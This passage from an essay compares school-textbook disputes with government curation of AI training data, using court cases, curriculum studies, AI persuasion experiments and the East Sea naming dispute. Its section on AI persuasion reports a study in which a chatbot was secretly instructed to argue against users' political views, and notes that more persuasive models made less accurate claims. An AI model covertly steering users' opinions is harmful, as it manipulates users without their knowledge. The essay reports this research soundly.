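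People who testify are not a representative sample of Texas voters, so a board that overrules them may still have public support. The procedure also has two advantages over Seoul's. Anyone can look up how each member voted, and Texans will elect board members again before the first standards take effect. But it does little for a minority that expects to keep losing. Muslim parents were heard, and the majority was free to ignore them. Gutmann's first limit would also require that pupils taught under the new standards can still weigh different accounts of slavery or Islam, and a board vote cannot settle whether they can.

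Elected members are not especially good at catching mistakes either. In February 2026 they voted 9–6 to approve about 4,200 corrections and changes to Bluebonnet Learning, a curriculum with biblical content that the state's own agency had produced. Some members asked whether the errors meant Texas should change how it reviews materials (Edison, 2026, *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum*).

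### A chapter on corrupt judges

India's National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), a body under the central government, writes model textbooks that schools across the country use. In 2022 it cut passages on the 2002 riots in Gujarat and a chapter on the courts of the Mughal emperors, who were Muslim. It said it wanted to lighten pupils' workload after the pandemic. Critics said the cuts suited the governing Hindu nationalist party, whose leader, Narendra Modi, had headed Gujarat's government during the riots. NCERT made these decisions itself, and two of the scholars who had advised on its political science textbooks later asked it to remove their names from the books.

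The most recent deletion came from the Supreme Court. A new social science textbook for Class 8 (pupils aged about 13) described judicial corruption and the backlog of cases as problems for the courts. On 26 February 2026 the judges took up the matter on their own initiative. Verfassungsblog's *When the Protector Becomes the Prosecutor* (2026) reports that, before hearing anyone, they banned the book, ordered officials to seize every copy and threatened the authors with criminal contempt proceedings.

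NCERT withdrew the whole book and apologised unconditionally on 10 March (News On AIR, *NCERT Withdraws Grade 8 Social Science Textbook 'Exploring Society'*, 2026). The next day the court imposed what Scholars at Risk (2026) calls a "life ban" on three academics who had worked on the chapter, including Michel Danino, who chaired NCERT's social science group. The court later lifted the ban (Kumar and Kumar, *The Supreme Court of India and Invisibilization of Judicial Corruption*, 2026). An expert panel appointed by the central government suggested revisions, NCERT replaced the chapter, and the court closed the case on 1 September (Careers360, *Supreme Court closes suo motu case*, 2026).

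Independence from the government is evidently not enough when people are deciding on text about themselves. Supporters of independent decision-making would let judges, among others, rule on contested text. India's Supreme Court is independent of ministers, yet it suppressed a passage about judges' own profession before anyone had a chance to argue that the passage was accurate. Judges in Japan had earlier asked whether a ministry's deletion matched the published scholarship.

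In the new edition, NCERT acknowledges that it published the book after a review "in compliance with" the court's directions, according to Telangana Today's *NCERT revises Class 8 textbook, removes controversial judiciary content*. Pupils can therefore learn from the book that judges influenced its chapter on the judiciary.

### Objective, critical and pluralistic teaching

European law leaves the choice of text to governments but restricts how they may teach it. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), three couples objected to compulsory sex education that Danish state schools taught as part of ordinary subjects. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them, holding that a state may teach things that offend some parents as long as it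 conveys them in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and does not aim to indoctrinate.

Norway failed the test. In 1997 the country merged its lessons on Christianity and on other beliefs into one compulsory subject. Humanist parents wanted their children excused from all of it, but the law allowed only partial exemptions, for activities that a family regarded as practising another religion. In *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the parents by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that Christianity took up the largest share of the syllabus, given its place in Norwegian history, but objected that the lessons also gave Christianity a different kind of treatment, starting with a law under which schools were to help give pupils a Christian upbringing.

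The exemption could not make up for this. Parents had to follow the lesson plans closely enough to spot the objectionable parts in advance, and they might have to reveal their beliefs to the school when explaining their requests.

The eight dissenters read the same law differently. Their joint opinion, reproduced by Lexploria, pointed out that schools were to give a Christian upbringing only with parents' "agreement and cooperation", and that teachers were not to preach. Such an even split over one syllabus shows that nobody can apply the test of "objective, critical and pluralistic" teaching mechanically. Norway changed the school subject in 2008. The court still uses the test, and in 2014 relied on it to find against Turkey over religious lessons that neglected the Alevi minority.

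### Government speech in the United States

American courts, by contrast, first ask whose speech a text is. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate what other people say, but the government can generally choose its own message when it speaks. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a city had accepted a Ten Commandments monument for a public park but turned down one from a small religious group called Summum. The Supreme Court held that permanent monuments in a public park are the city's own speech, so the city did not have to balance the views they expressed. Residents could vote out the city's officials at the next election, and the Constitution's ban on establishing a religion still applied.

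The doctrine has limits. In 2022 the court ruled that Boston could not claim the flags on a city flagpole as its own speech, because the city had let private groups raise almost any flag they liked and had exercised no real control over the messages.

The most troublesome disputes have been about libraries. In 1975 a school board on Long Island removed books that it considered "anti-American, anti-Christian, anti-Sem[i]tic, and just plain filthy". Students sued, and *Board of Education v. Pico* reached the Supreme Court in 1982. Four justices thought that a board could not remove library books merely because it disliked their ideas, but even they left boards much more discretion over compulsory lessons than over libraries, where pupils choose what to read. A fifth justice wanted a trial on the facts before considering the constitutional question, so no majority agreed on a rule. Education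 Next (2022) concludes that most alleged book bans are probably lawful and that the restraints on school districts are political.

*Little v. Llano County* weakened *Pico* further. Officials in a rural Texas county had removed more than a dozen books from the public library, including some on race and gender and some humorous ones about flatulence (PBS's *Supreme Court declines to hear appeal on Texas book ban case* (2025)). In May 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that library users cannot challenge such removals under the First Amendment. Part of the majority added that a library's collection is government speech. *Brief in Opposition* (Mitchell, 2025) argued for the county that the amendment forbids the government to abridge speech but does not require it to help people get books.

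The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Little v. Llano County*, 2025), so the ruling still binds courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (Publishers Weekly, *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County*, 2025). The refusal sets no national rule, and even Mitchell had told the justices to wait until other appeals courts had ruled. Some of those courts have similar cases before them (School Library Journal, *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County*), so the question could return to the Supreme Court.

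Parents with religious objections have done better. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, decided in June 2025, Muslim and Christian parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, objected to the use of storybooks with gay and transgender characters in primary schools. The school board had let families withdraw their children from those lessons, then stopped. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court left the books in the classroom but ordered the board to notify parents and allow withdrawals while the lawsuit continued. The Court reasoned that compulsory lessons of this kind burdened the parents' right to bring up their children in their religion.

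These American cases protect people unevenly. A parent who objects to a lesson on religious grounds may be able to have their own child excused from it, but a parent who thinks the lesson is bad history has no comparable right and has to seek change through elections. The European test protects humanist as well as religious convictions, but it doesn't cover a complaint that the ministry has its facts wrong. Of the courts discussed here, only Japan's gave an author a remedy because officials had misjudged the evidence.

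Gutmann would let public schools excuse some children from practices their parents oppose, as long as the exemption does not make the school repressive or discriminatory. She would leave this choice to schools rather than make exemption a constitutional right.

### The Beutelsbach consensus

West German educators found a way to teach politics despite their own political disagreements. In the 1970s, conservatives and left-wingers were fighting bitterly over how to teach the subject. Experts from both sides met in Beutelsbach in 1976. The following year one of them, Hans-Georg Wehling, wrote up what he thought the two sides had in common. Germany's federal agency for civic education reprinted his text in a collection on the later debate (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (2016)). Generations of German teachers have followed Wehling's text, although no parliament passed it.

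The Beutelsbach Consensus has three principles. First, teachers must not overwhelm pupils with a desired opinion and so prevent them from forming their own. Second, whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in class. *Controversial Issues in the Political Classroom*, by Bruen and Grammes, quotes this rule in several languages. Third, pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence that situation. Wehling was looking for only a minimal consensus, according to the text reprinted by Berufsbildung NRW.

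The second principle matters most here, because a teacher can follow it without deciding who is right. In a lesson on the Gwangju uprising, the teacher would give the event's legal name, say that some politicians still call it a riot, and explain what each side says about the residents who took up arms. Pupils would then argue about it. A teacher who used only the legal name or only the word "riot" would break the rule.

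North Korea's supposed role is harder to teach, because the claim is politically controversial but has no evidence behind it. If teachers had to leave every public dispute open, anyone with enough followers could get a falsehood taught as an open question. German teachers have the same difficulty with climate change denial. *On Understanding Controversy in Historical-Political Learning* describes a continuing debate about whether teachers must leave everything that society disputes to pupils' own judgement, or may teach some controversies towards a fixed conclusion. It is probably sensible for teachers to report the dispute and also say what the evidence shows.

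Blanck (2023), in *Vom Beutelsbacher Konsens zur erwägungsorientierten Kontroversität*, instead criticises the rule for covering only what scholars and politicians already dispute, which means a view that nobody prominent holds never reaches the classroom. Under Chun Doo-hwan, who suppressed the press, someone who relied on South Korea's newspapers might have found little controversy about Gwangju. The rule cannot replace the freedom to disagree in public, and it works best in countries that have that freedom.

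### How the procedures fared

The Beutelsbach principles cover how a teacher should present a disputed matter, regardless of who chose the textbook. The procedures for choosing a textbook or avoiding one had mixed results.

| Procedure | Example | How it held or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of private books | Japan | It has lasted since the war. Publishers still compete, and Ienaga could sue and sell the rejected book elsewhere. Courts corrected only a few deletions, and the ministry now requires its own view. |
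| Elected board | Texas | It produced a decision with recorded votes that a later board can reverse. Opponents got hearings but few changes. |
| Single state text | South Korea | It failed. Almost no school wanted the book once schools had a choice, and the next president scrapped it. |
| Expert commission | India | The panel's revisions ended the court case, but judges had banned the original chapter before the experts started. |
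| Opt-out | Norway; Maryland | Norway's partial exemption failed because parents had to monitor lessons and risk revealing their beliefs. Maryland parents won notice and withdrawal, which left the books unchanged for everyone else. |

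## How far the comparison with school textbooks holds

People fight over textbooks because they expect textbooks to change what pupils believe. Economists have tested this by comparing the last pupils to study an old curriculum with the first to study its replacement.

### What official teaching does to beliefs

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school politics course, a few provinces at a time. The new books taught that the government's authority rests on the rule of law, that political participation stays orderly only under the party's leadership, and that markets left alone cause waste and instability. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. In each province, pupils who had started high school a year before the change kept the old books and took an entrance exam based on them.

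Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013 and estimated the effect of the new books with this equation:

$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta N_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp}$$

Here $y_{icp}$ is the answer of student $i$, who started high school in year $c$ in province $p$. The term $\gamma_c$ accounts for what students who started in the same year have in common, and $\delta_p$ accounts for what students in the same province have in common. $N_{cp}$ is 1 if the student had the new books and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the effect of the new books, and $\varepsilon_{icp}$ covers everything else.

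Students with the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were mostly 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Trust in banks and foreign investors did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting in general. On the median question, the books persuaded about 8 percent of the students who would otherwise have rejected the government's view.

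The government failed on other goals. The books had no significant effect on national identity or political activity, and attitudes to protecting the environment moved slightly away from what the government intended.

Only 18.6 percent of the undergraduates replied. Peking University students are good at absorbing lessons but have a reputation for liberal views, so the effect on other pupils could be larger or smaller. Both groups had studied government textbooks, so the results show the effect of replacing one official account with another, not how official text compares with independent text.

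The evidence from the United States concerns evolution. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded its place in their science standards and 15 reduced it. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, used a scale on which 0 means no coverage or creationist coverage and 1 means very full coverage. Moving from 0 to 1 made people 33.3 percentage points more likely to accept human evolution as adults. As 58 percent of the sample accepted it, the persuasion rate was

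$$\frac{0.333}{1 - 0.58} \approx 79\%$$

Religious belief and political attitudes did not change. The estimate is based on about 1,800 adults. Most pupils had been taught some evolution before their state's reform, so the 79 percent figure is for a bigger change than most of them experienced. Evolution is also settled science, so Arold's result shows that schools can spread a fact that many families doubt, which is different from changing a moral judgement.

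Taiwan, a democracy, changed how its junior high schools taught a contested subject in 1997, when they adopted textbooks that treated Taiwan's history separately from China's. Chen, Lin and Yang (2022), in *Curriculum and National Identity*, compared people born just before and just after the cut-off for the new books. At about age 20, readers of the new books were 18 percentage points more likely to call themselves only Taiwanese, rather than both Taiwanese and Chinese. By about 30, the gap had closed because readers of the old books had caught up. The new books had little effect on views about independence.

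That estimate may be fragile. In *Not Always a Panacea*, Hong and Lyu report that it changes sign when they use a narrower, statistically optimal range of birth dates. They also studied a 2006 high school curriculum meant to strengthen Taiwanese identity, and found that it strengthened Chinese identity as well. Pupils who had studied it followed more news about both Taiwan and China, so the lessons may have made them curious about the side the government wanted to play down. Their sample was small too, with roughly 35 people per school year in a typical survey.

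Official teaching can change beliefs, then, but governments cannot count on getting the change they want.

### What conversations with AI models do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

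Opinions about candidates are harder to move. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also affected behaviour such as donating money, whereas China's textbooks had no clear effect on political activity.

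In all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to discuss politics with a model set up to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

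Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Forty percent of the people assigned to the hidden arguments never received one, even after the team added features to steer conversations towards economics. But low exposure explains only part of the difference, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

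If the effect of the open conversation faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left after a month. That is within the range of effects from China's textbook reform, though Cantoni's team measured attitudes at least several months, and often years, after students had left school. One conversation can affect attitudes about as much as a school course, at least for a while, but few people have such conversations unless they are paid to.

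None of this measures the effect of an official corpus, because the researchers told the models what to argue. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closest. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. A model slanted by its training text would probably work similarly, influencing mainly the people who ask about the subject.

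### Compulsion

Pupils have to study the textbook and pass an exam on it. Arold found that changes in the standards had almost no effect on what pupils knew about evolution in private schools, which did not have to follow them. The estimate is too imprecise to prove that the two kinds of school differ, but it fits the idea that much of a textbook's influence comes from the obligation to learn it.

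Chatbot users choose their own subjects and rarely choose politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics, policy or social issues of any kind in about 6 percent. An official corpus that companies are free to ignore is therefore less of a threat to independent thought than a compulsory textbook, which helps the case for letting elected governments supply training text.

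The study gives less support to the argument that governments should keep out because users can always switch chatbots. Users can escape a slant by switching only if they notice it and care enough to leave. Participants who received hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as other participants and trusted it about as much.

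### The name on the cover

About 94 percent of the students in Cantoni's survey picked out the cover of the politics textbook they had used at school. They presumably knew the government was behind the textbook, and it changed their views anyway. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in the American election experiment also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A label saying that a ministry supplied some of a model's training text might therefore do little to protect users from its influence.

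The name on a textbook's cover also lets people know whom to blame. Ienaga could sue Japan's education ministry because he knew who had ordered the deletions. A chatbot user who gets a slanted answer about a housing policy cannot tell whether it came from a ministry's report, a newspaper that copied the report, or an example the company wrote. This weakens the case for elected governments, because voters cannot punish a minister for a choice they cannot see, and strengthens the case for citizens and independent experts, who would need records of where the data came from to do their work.

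### Reading the whole text

Taiwan's 1997 history textbook had 116 pages. Chen and colleagues report that Taiwan's four main newspapers published 341 articles about the new textbook series in two months, and anyone who doubted a critic's quotation could check the page. Reading the 6.5 billion tokens in Taiwan's AI training corpus would take almost 150 years at 250 tokens a minute, eight hours a day.

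Researchers can search a published corpus by computer, much as Cantoni's team counted words in the Chinese textbooks, but they can't search a finished model this way and have to ask it questions instead. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) introduces a test that covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and measures whether a model's answers more closely resemble a factual or a revisionist account of each event. Such a test can miss a slant on events it leaves out, whereas someone who reads a whole textbook has seen every sentence.

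Testing a chatbot's answers still has an advantage over reading its training data, because outsiders can do it without the company's permission to look at that data. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect it by asking a model the same questions over time.

Training sets are harder to read than textbooks. This difference most strengthens the case for review by independent experts, because the work takes time and skill that few voters have. It does not strengthen the case for keeping governments out, since companies' training sets are just as hard to read and most are secret.

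### The teacher in between

A textbook usually reaches pupils through a teacher, who can skip a chapter or tell the class that it is wrong. This can be risky; in 1925 a Tennessee court convicted John Scopes of teaching evolution. Most teachers stay close to the official line. In a national survey that Arold cites, 88 percent of biology teachers in public high schools said they focused heavily on what pupils needed to know to meet the standards. But when states changed those standards, teachers changed how much time they spent on evolution, but not whether they gave their own opinion of it.

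Chatbot users have no equivalent of the teacher who presents a textbook to a class. A company's staff can offset a ministry's account with other training examples, but their decision applies to millions of users at once, while a teacher's applies to one class. Users can also ask a chatbot for the opposing case, which a printed book cannot provide on request, but this mainly helps people who already suspect there is one.

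A government that wants to guarantee a model's values may welcome the lack of teachers, since there is nobody to depart from the approved account. For everyone else, the lack of teachers is a reason to want several models whose makers chose their training text independently. This supports keeping governments out of curation, provided that the models actually differ.

### Borders

South Korea can denounce Japan's textbooks, but its own pupils do not have to read them. Still, textbook standards can have some influence outside the places that set them. Arold notes that books used in small American states may follow the standards of larger ones, so board members elected in Texas can influence lessons in states where nobody could vote for them.

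Training data crosses borders much more easily than textbooks do. Developers anywhere can download the Shanghai dataset WanJuan or apply to use Taiwan's corpus. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed a model's answers in other languages.

Any argument that depends on a government's relationship with its own people is weaker when a model is used abroad. Taiwan's voters can authorise a ministry to describe Taiwan's history for them, but not for users in Malaysia. The Chinese government's claim is weaker still, because it rests on responsibility for public order, and Beijing has no such responsibility in Thailand. Communities have a better claim. Māori speakers, for example, have the same interest in recordings of their voices wherever a company uses them. Experts from several countries could review a corpus that developers use abroad, since no single electorate includes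 all the users.

### Mixing and diluting

Pupils who are given an official textbook receive the whole text. In the reform that Cantoni's team studied, every Chinese province except Shanghai used the same politics textbooks. In 2017 the government set up a commission to replace local versions of school textbooks with national ones, according to The China Story's *The Changing 'Dream' in the Classroom*.

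A developer can use a tenth of an official corpus, surround it with trillions of other tokens or leave it out. Later training can also matter more than the text a government supplies. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but the models did not become significantly more persuasive. When the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive, the effect rose by 2.3 points. This suggests that selecting a model's answers may give someone more power over it than supplying its training examples, although the experiment measured persuasiveness rather than political slant, which a few dozen examples can change.

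Supplying text therefore gives an elected government less control than approving a textbook does, which makes it easier to justify. For the same reason, a citizens' assembly or expert panel that advised only the ministry would have no say in many important decisions. To influence the finished model, the assembly or panel would have to persuade or oblige the company to follow its advice.

### Which lessons carry over

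The lesson of India's banned textbook chapter on corrupt judges applies equally to training data. A court or ministry has the same reason to remove unflattering text about itself from a training corpus as from a textbook.

The test that Ienaga won on, whether the ministry had misdescribed the scholarship, applies in part to training data. A judge could use it to review a ministry's removal of a particular document from a corpus, if the ministry kept a record of the removal. The judge could not easily apply it to a chatbot's answer, because the company's other text and later training would also have affected the answer.

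The Texas board could vote on standards that its members and the public were able to read. Thousands of datasets are too much to read, so a legislature could not vote on every disputed passage, though it could vote on the rules for choosing the datasets. Exemptions would fail for a similar reason, since Norwegian parents struggled to monitor even a single school subject and no user could monitor a whole training set.

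South Korea's experience with its single history textbook suggests that an official text loses much of its influence when people can refuse it. Developers can also refuse an official corpus, but their users may never learn whether they did.

The comparison with textbooks is closest in China, which has rules for screening training data and approving chatbots. A user who switches from one approved chatbot to another gets a model built under the same rules, much as a pupil who changes schools gets the same politics textbook. A government that only publishes text and lets people choose their models has much less power over those people. It needs fewer restraints than a school system, until it makes a particular model compulsory in classrooms or public offices.

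## How a disputed statement could be handled in a training set

A government could limit its official corpus to facts. Ministries would supply treaties, statistics and dictionaries and leave opinions to others. Many supporters of elected governments could accept this limit, and it would remove much of what worries people who want governments to stay out of training data. But officials would still choose which facts to include and what to call things.

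The name of the sea between the Korean Peninsula and Japan is a good test case. South Korea calls it the East Sea and Japan calls it the Sea of Japan, and each government can defend its name almost entirely with true statements.

### What true sentences leave out

Suppose each government writes a paragraph about the sea's name for its own corpus. Tokyo could write that the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets standards for nautical charts, has listed the "Japan Sea" since 1929. Seoul could write that Korea was under Japanese colonial rule in 1929 and had no part in the decision (The Korea Times, *New IHO digital mapping standard effectively retires 'Sea of Japan' label*, 2026). Both statements are true, but a model trained only on Tokyo's paragraph would get a very different idea of how the sea got its name than one trained only on Seoul's.

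Both governments have also counted the names on old maps. In 2004 South Korea examined 762 maps and found 122 with "Sea of Japan" and 440 with "Sea of Korea", "Oriental Sea" or "East Sea". In its own surveys of about 3,500 maps, Japan found 1,959 with "Sea of Japan" and 471 with "Sea of Korea". Either government could publish its own total without saying anything false. The totals seem to conflict mainly because most of the Korean sample dates from the 18th century and most of the Japanese sample from the 19th. In both governments' counts, "Sea of Japan" was the less common choice on 18th-century maps and the more common one on 19th-century maps.

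A ministry that wanted to stay out of the dispute would still need a name for the sea. Even a table of squid catches would use one in its column headings, and a model trained on thousands of such tables would learn that name.

Limiting a corpus to facts would still help by removing exaggerations, though editors would have to choose which facts to include. The Government of Japan states that the United Nations recognised "Sea of Japan" as the standard geographical term in 2004. The Republic of Korea (2025) told the UN's expert group on geographical names that the UN Secretariat uses the name only as an administrative practice, and that this is not an official UN position. Both governments could accept the sentence "The UN Secretariat often uses 'Sea of Japan' in its documents."

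### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose South Korea's government commissions example answers for fine-tuning, and one question asks for the name of the sea between Korea and Japan. The shortest answer gives only the official name:

> It's the East Sea.

A model taught only "East Sea" would not learn that the name is disputed. Japanese users would object, just as Koreans would object to a Japanese corpus that taught only "Sea of Japan". The Japanese government also objects on practical grounds, arguing that if every country named seas by their direction from its own coast, the world would have countless East Seas and West Seas. However, a single name is easier to defend in a government's own service. South Korea plans to launch a public chatbot for matters such as taxation on 15 December, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).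 Most users would expect it to write as the government does.

Another answer gives both names and explains the dispute:

> Japan calls the sea between it and Korea the Sea of Japan, which is also the more common name in English. South Korea calls it the East Sea and wants maps to show both names, because Korea was under Japanese rule when an international body listed the sea under Japan's name in 1929. Japan says its name was already established by then.

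If the training set used an answer that gave both "East Sea" and "Sea of Japan" and explained the dispute, a model would learn who prefers each name and why. That answer would give Seoul most of what it wants, though it looks like a compromise. In *East Sea*, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for both names, citing a 1977 UN resolution that recommends this when countries sharing a geographical feature cannot agree on a name. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017) wants "Sea of Japan" alone, and Japanese diplomats have objected at the UN even to the phrase "the disagreement on the naming of the sea".

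Some Koreans also object to calling Dokdo, or Takeshima in Japanese, disputed. Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"* reports that Seo Kyungduk, a Korean professor, wrote to OpenAI to complain that ChatGPT was wrong to describe a territorial dispute with Japan. People on each side deny that a dispute exists where the present situation suits them, so a developer cannot wait for both sides to agree before calling something disputed.

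The name could also depend on the user's language:

> *In Korean:* It's the East Sea.
>
> *In Japanese:* It's the Sea of Japan.

The training set could use a different name in each language, as the two governments did in a 1965 fisheries agreement. A model would then learn to treat the names as translations, like "English Channel" and "La Manche". Most users in both countries would probably be content, but they would not find out about the dispute, and the developer would still have to pick a name for English.

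For territory, this approach would give each side its own version of the facts. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked in Russian who owned Crimea, and "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian. When prompted to act as a UN peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute, to Vietnam in English and to China in Chinese. *Same question, different history* (2026) sets out a test for such effects, covering 21 disputes in 12 languages. For each dispute, the test includes languages not associated with any claimant, which helps to separate a national slant from the ordinary effect of asking in another language.

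Finally, the government could leave the question out of its examples. The model would then keep whatever name it had learned in pre-training. A columnist noted in the Taipei Times that ChatGPT was still using "Sea of Japan" in 2025, so Koreans would have the most reason to object if the English examples left the question out.

The IHO took a similar approach to charts. In April 2026 its members adopted S-130, a standard that identifies seas by number and lets countries use the names they prefer in their own products, according to the IHO's *Historic Outcomes at 2026 Assembly* (2026). South Korea's foreign ministry credited its own diplomacy. The Japan Times (2020) reported that Japan's foreign minister had also presented the proposal as a success for Japan, because "Japan Sea" would remain on paper. Chart software can store a number and display a local name, but a chatbot has to answer in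 words. If the example is left out, the name it uses will depend on whoever wrote the rest of the training text.

### A rule that works in one direction

South Korean researchers have already had to choose how to handle disputed statements. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (Yoo, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes KCaQA, a set of 34,128 fine-tuning examples based on the national social studies curriculum. The researchers made it as part of a state project on sovereign AI, using language models to write, check and revise questions and answers in Korean, English, Chinese and Japanese.

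One rule for the checks, which follows the foreign ministry, requires an answer that mentions the "Sea of Japan" to include "East Sea" as well. An answer that mentions only "East Sea" passes. A similar rule requires "Dokdo" alongside "Takeshima". One sample question is about why Dokdo belongs to South Korea, which presupposes that it does.

Some Japanese answers still gave only "Sea of Japan", although the procedure allowed up to five revisions. The name probably appeared so often in the models' Japanese training text that the instruction did not always override it.

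Yoo and colleagues say they do not adjudicate unresolved controversies because that would add their own subjective judgements. They acknowledge that the curriculum is not neutral and that a model may amplify its biases. But using one government's terms in a dispute between two governments is also a decision. A Japanese team could use the same method with its own ministry's terms and also say that it does not adjudicate.

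### When one side is false

German teachers who follow the Beutelsbach consensus present topics as controversial when scholars and politicians dispute them. This works for the question of what to call the sea between Japan and Korea, because no discovery could show that one name is correct, but it does not work for every claim about the name. The Japan Times reported that South Korea claimed "Japan Sea" came into use under Japanese rule, between 1910 and 1945. Yet South Korea's foreign ministry traces the name to the missionary Matteo Ricci in 1602. A model that learned "historians disagree about whether the name is colonial in origin" would be wrong, because the records clearly show that the name predates Japanese rule.

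The claim that North Korea was behind the Gwangju uprising is a more serious case, because it has followers but no evidence. Suppose a developer treats it as controversial by collecting several answers to the same question, a fraction $p$ of which blame North Korea. If the model gives that answer with probability $q$, training tries to minimise

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This quantity is smallest when $q = p$. If half of the examples blame North Korea, the model will learn to do so about half the time. The developer could avoid this by writing one answer that sets out both positions at equal length, but readers would then conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. A better example would mention the claim without leaving the question open:

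> No. Chun Doo-hwan's government blamed North Korea but had no evidence. Some people still repeat the claim.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model more neutral, so too many balanced answers in the training set could also affect how the model answers on other subjects. A model trained on hundreds of "some say, others say" answers might start to hedge on questions that evidence has settled.

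Lists of disputes can encourage developers to treat an established fact as disputed. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on four East Asian disputes: two over islands, one over ancient kingdoms, and one over the "comfort women". It describes the last as "Sexual slavery of Korean women by Japan during WWII", which is a statement of fact. Governments still argue about how to deal with that history, but a developer who used the same two-sided template for all four disputes would make the slavery itself seem doubtful.

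### How to tell them apart

Philosophers of education have proposed several tests for what teachers should present as controversial. One asks whether people with relevant expertise agree, another whether the public disagrees, and another whether basic rights already settle the matter. They give different results:

| Claim | Expert agreement | Public disagreement | Basic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
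| "Sea of Japan" is the only correct name. | Open: evidence cannot decide it. | Open: the two countries disagree. | Open: neither name violates them. |
| North Korea was behind the Gwangju uprising. | Closed: no evidence supports it. | Open: some people believe it. | No answer: this is a question of fact. |
| The state should punish people for defending gay rights. | No answer: this is a question of values. | Open in many countries. | Closed: free speech rules it out. |

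Public disagreement is the easiest sign of a dispute to observe but the least reliable. Fake newspaper articles can make a settled fact look disputed, and censorship can hide disagreement about a policy. The result also depends on whom a developer asks. Presumably few South Koreans object to "East Sea" and few Japanese people object to "Sea of Japan", so a survey within either country would find little controversy over the name.

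Expert agreement is the best test for facts, but officials can misreport it, as Japan's education ministry did when it said there was no reliable research on Unit 731. Historians can establish who used a name and when, but not which name people should use now.

Basic rights can keep a majority from treating a minority's freedom as an open question. But countries interpret rights differently, and a government could classify ordinary policies as basic rights to protect them from criticism.

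A developer can use more than one test. They can use expert agreement to decide whether an example answer should state something as fact, and rights to decide whether it should defend a position. Public disagreement is a reason to mention that people differ, but not to treat their claims as equally well supported.

### TildeOpen and Russian-language text

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, partly with EU funding. Tilde had to decide what to do with text from Russia, which punishes disagreement. In every language, it blocked websites known for disinformation, including Russian state media that the EU has banned and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. It also blocked the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently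 to get them into training data.

After this step, the team still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. It sorted the documents into 200 clusters using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics from words that tend to appear together. It then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

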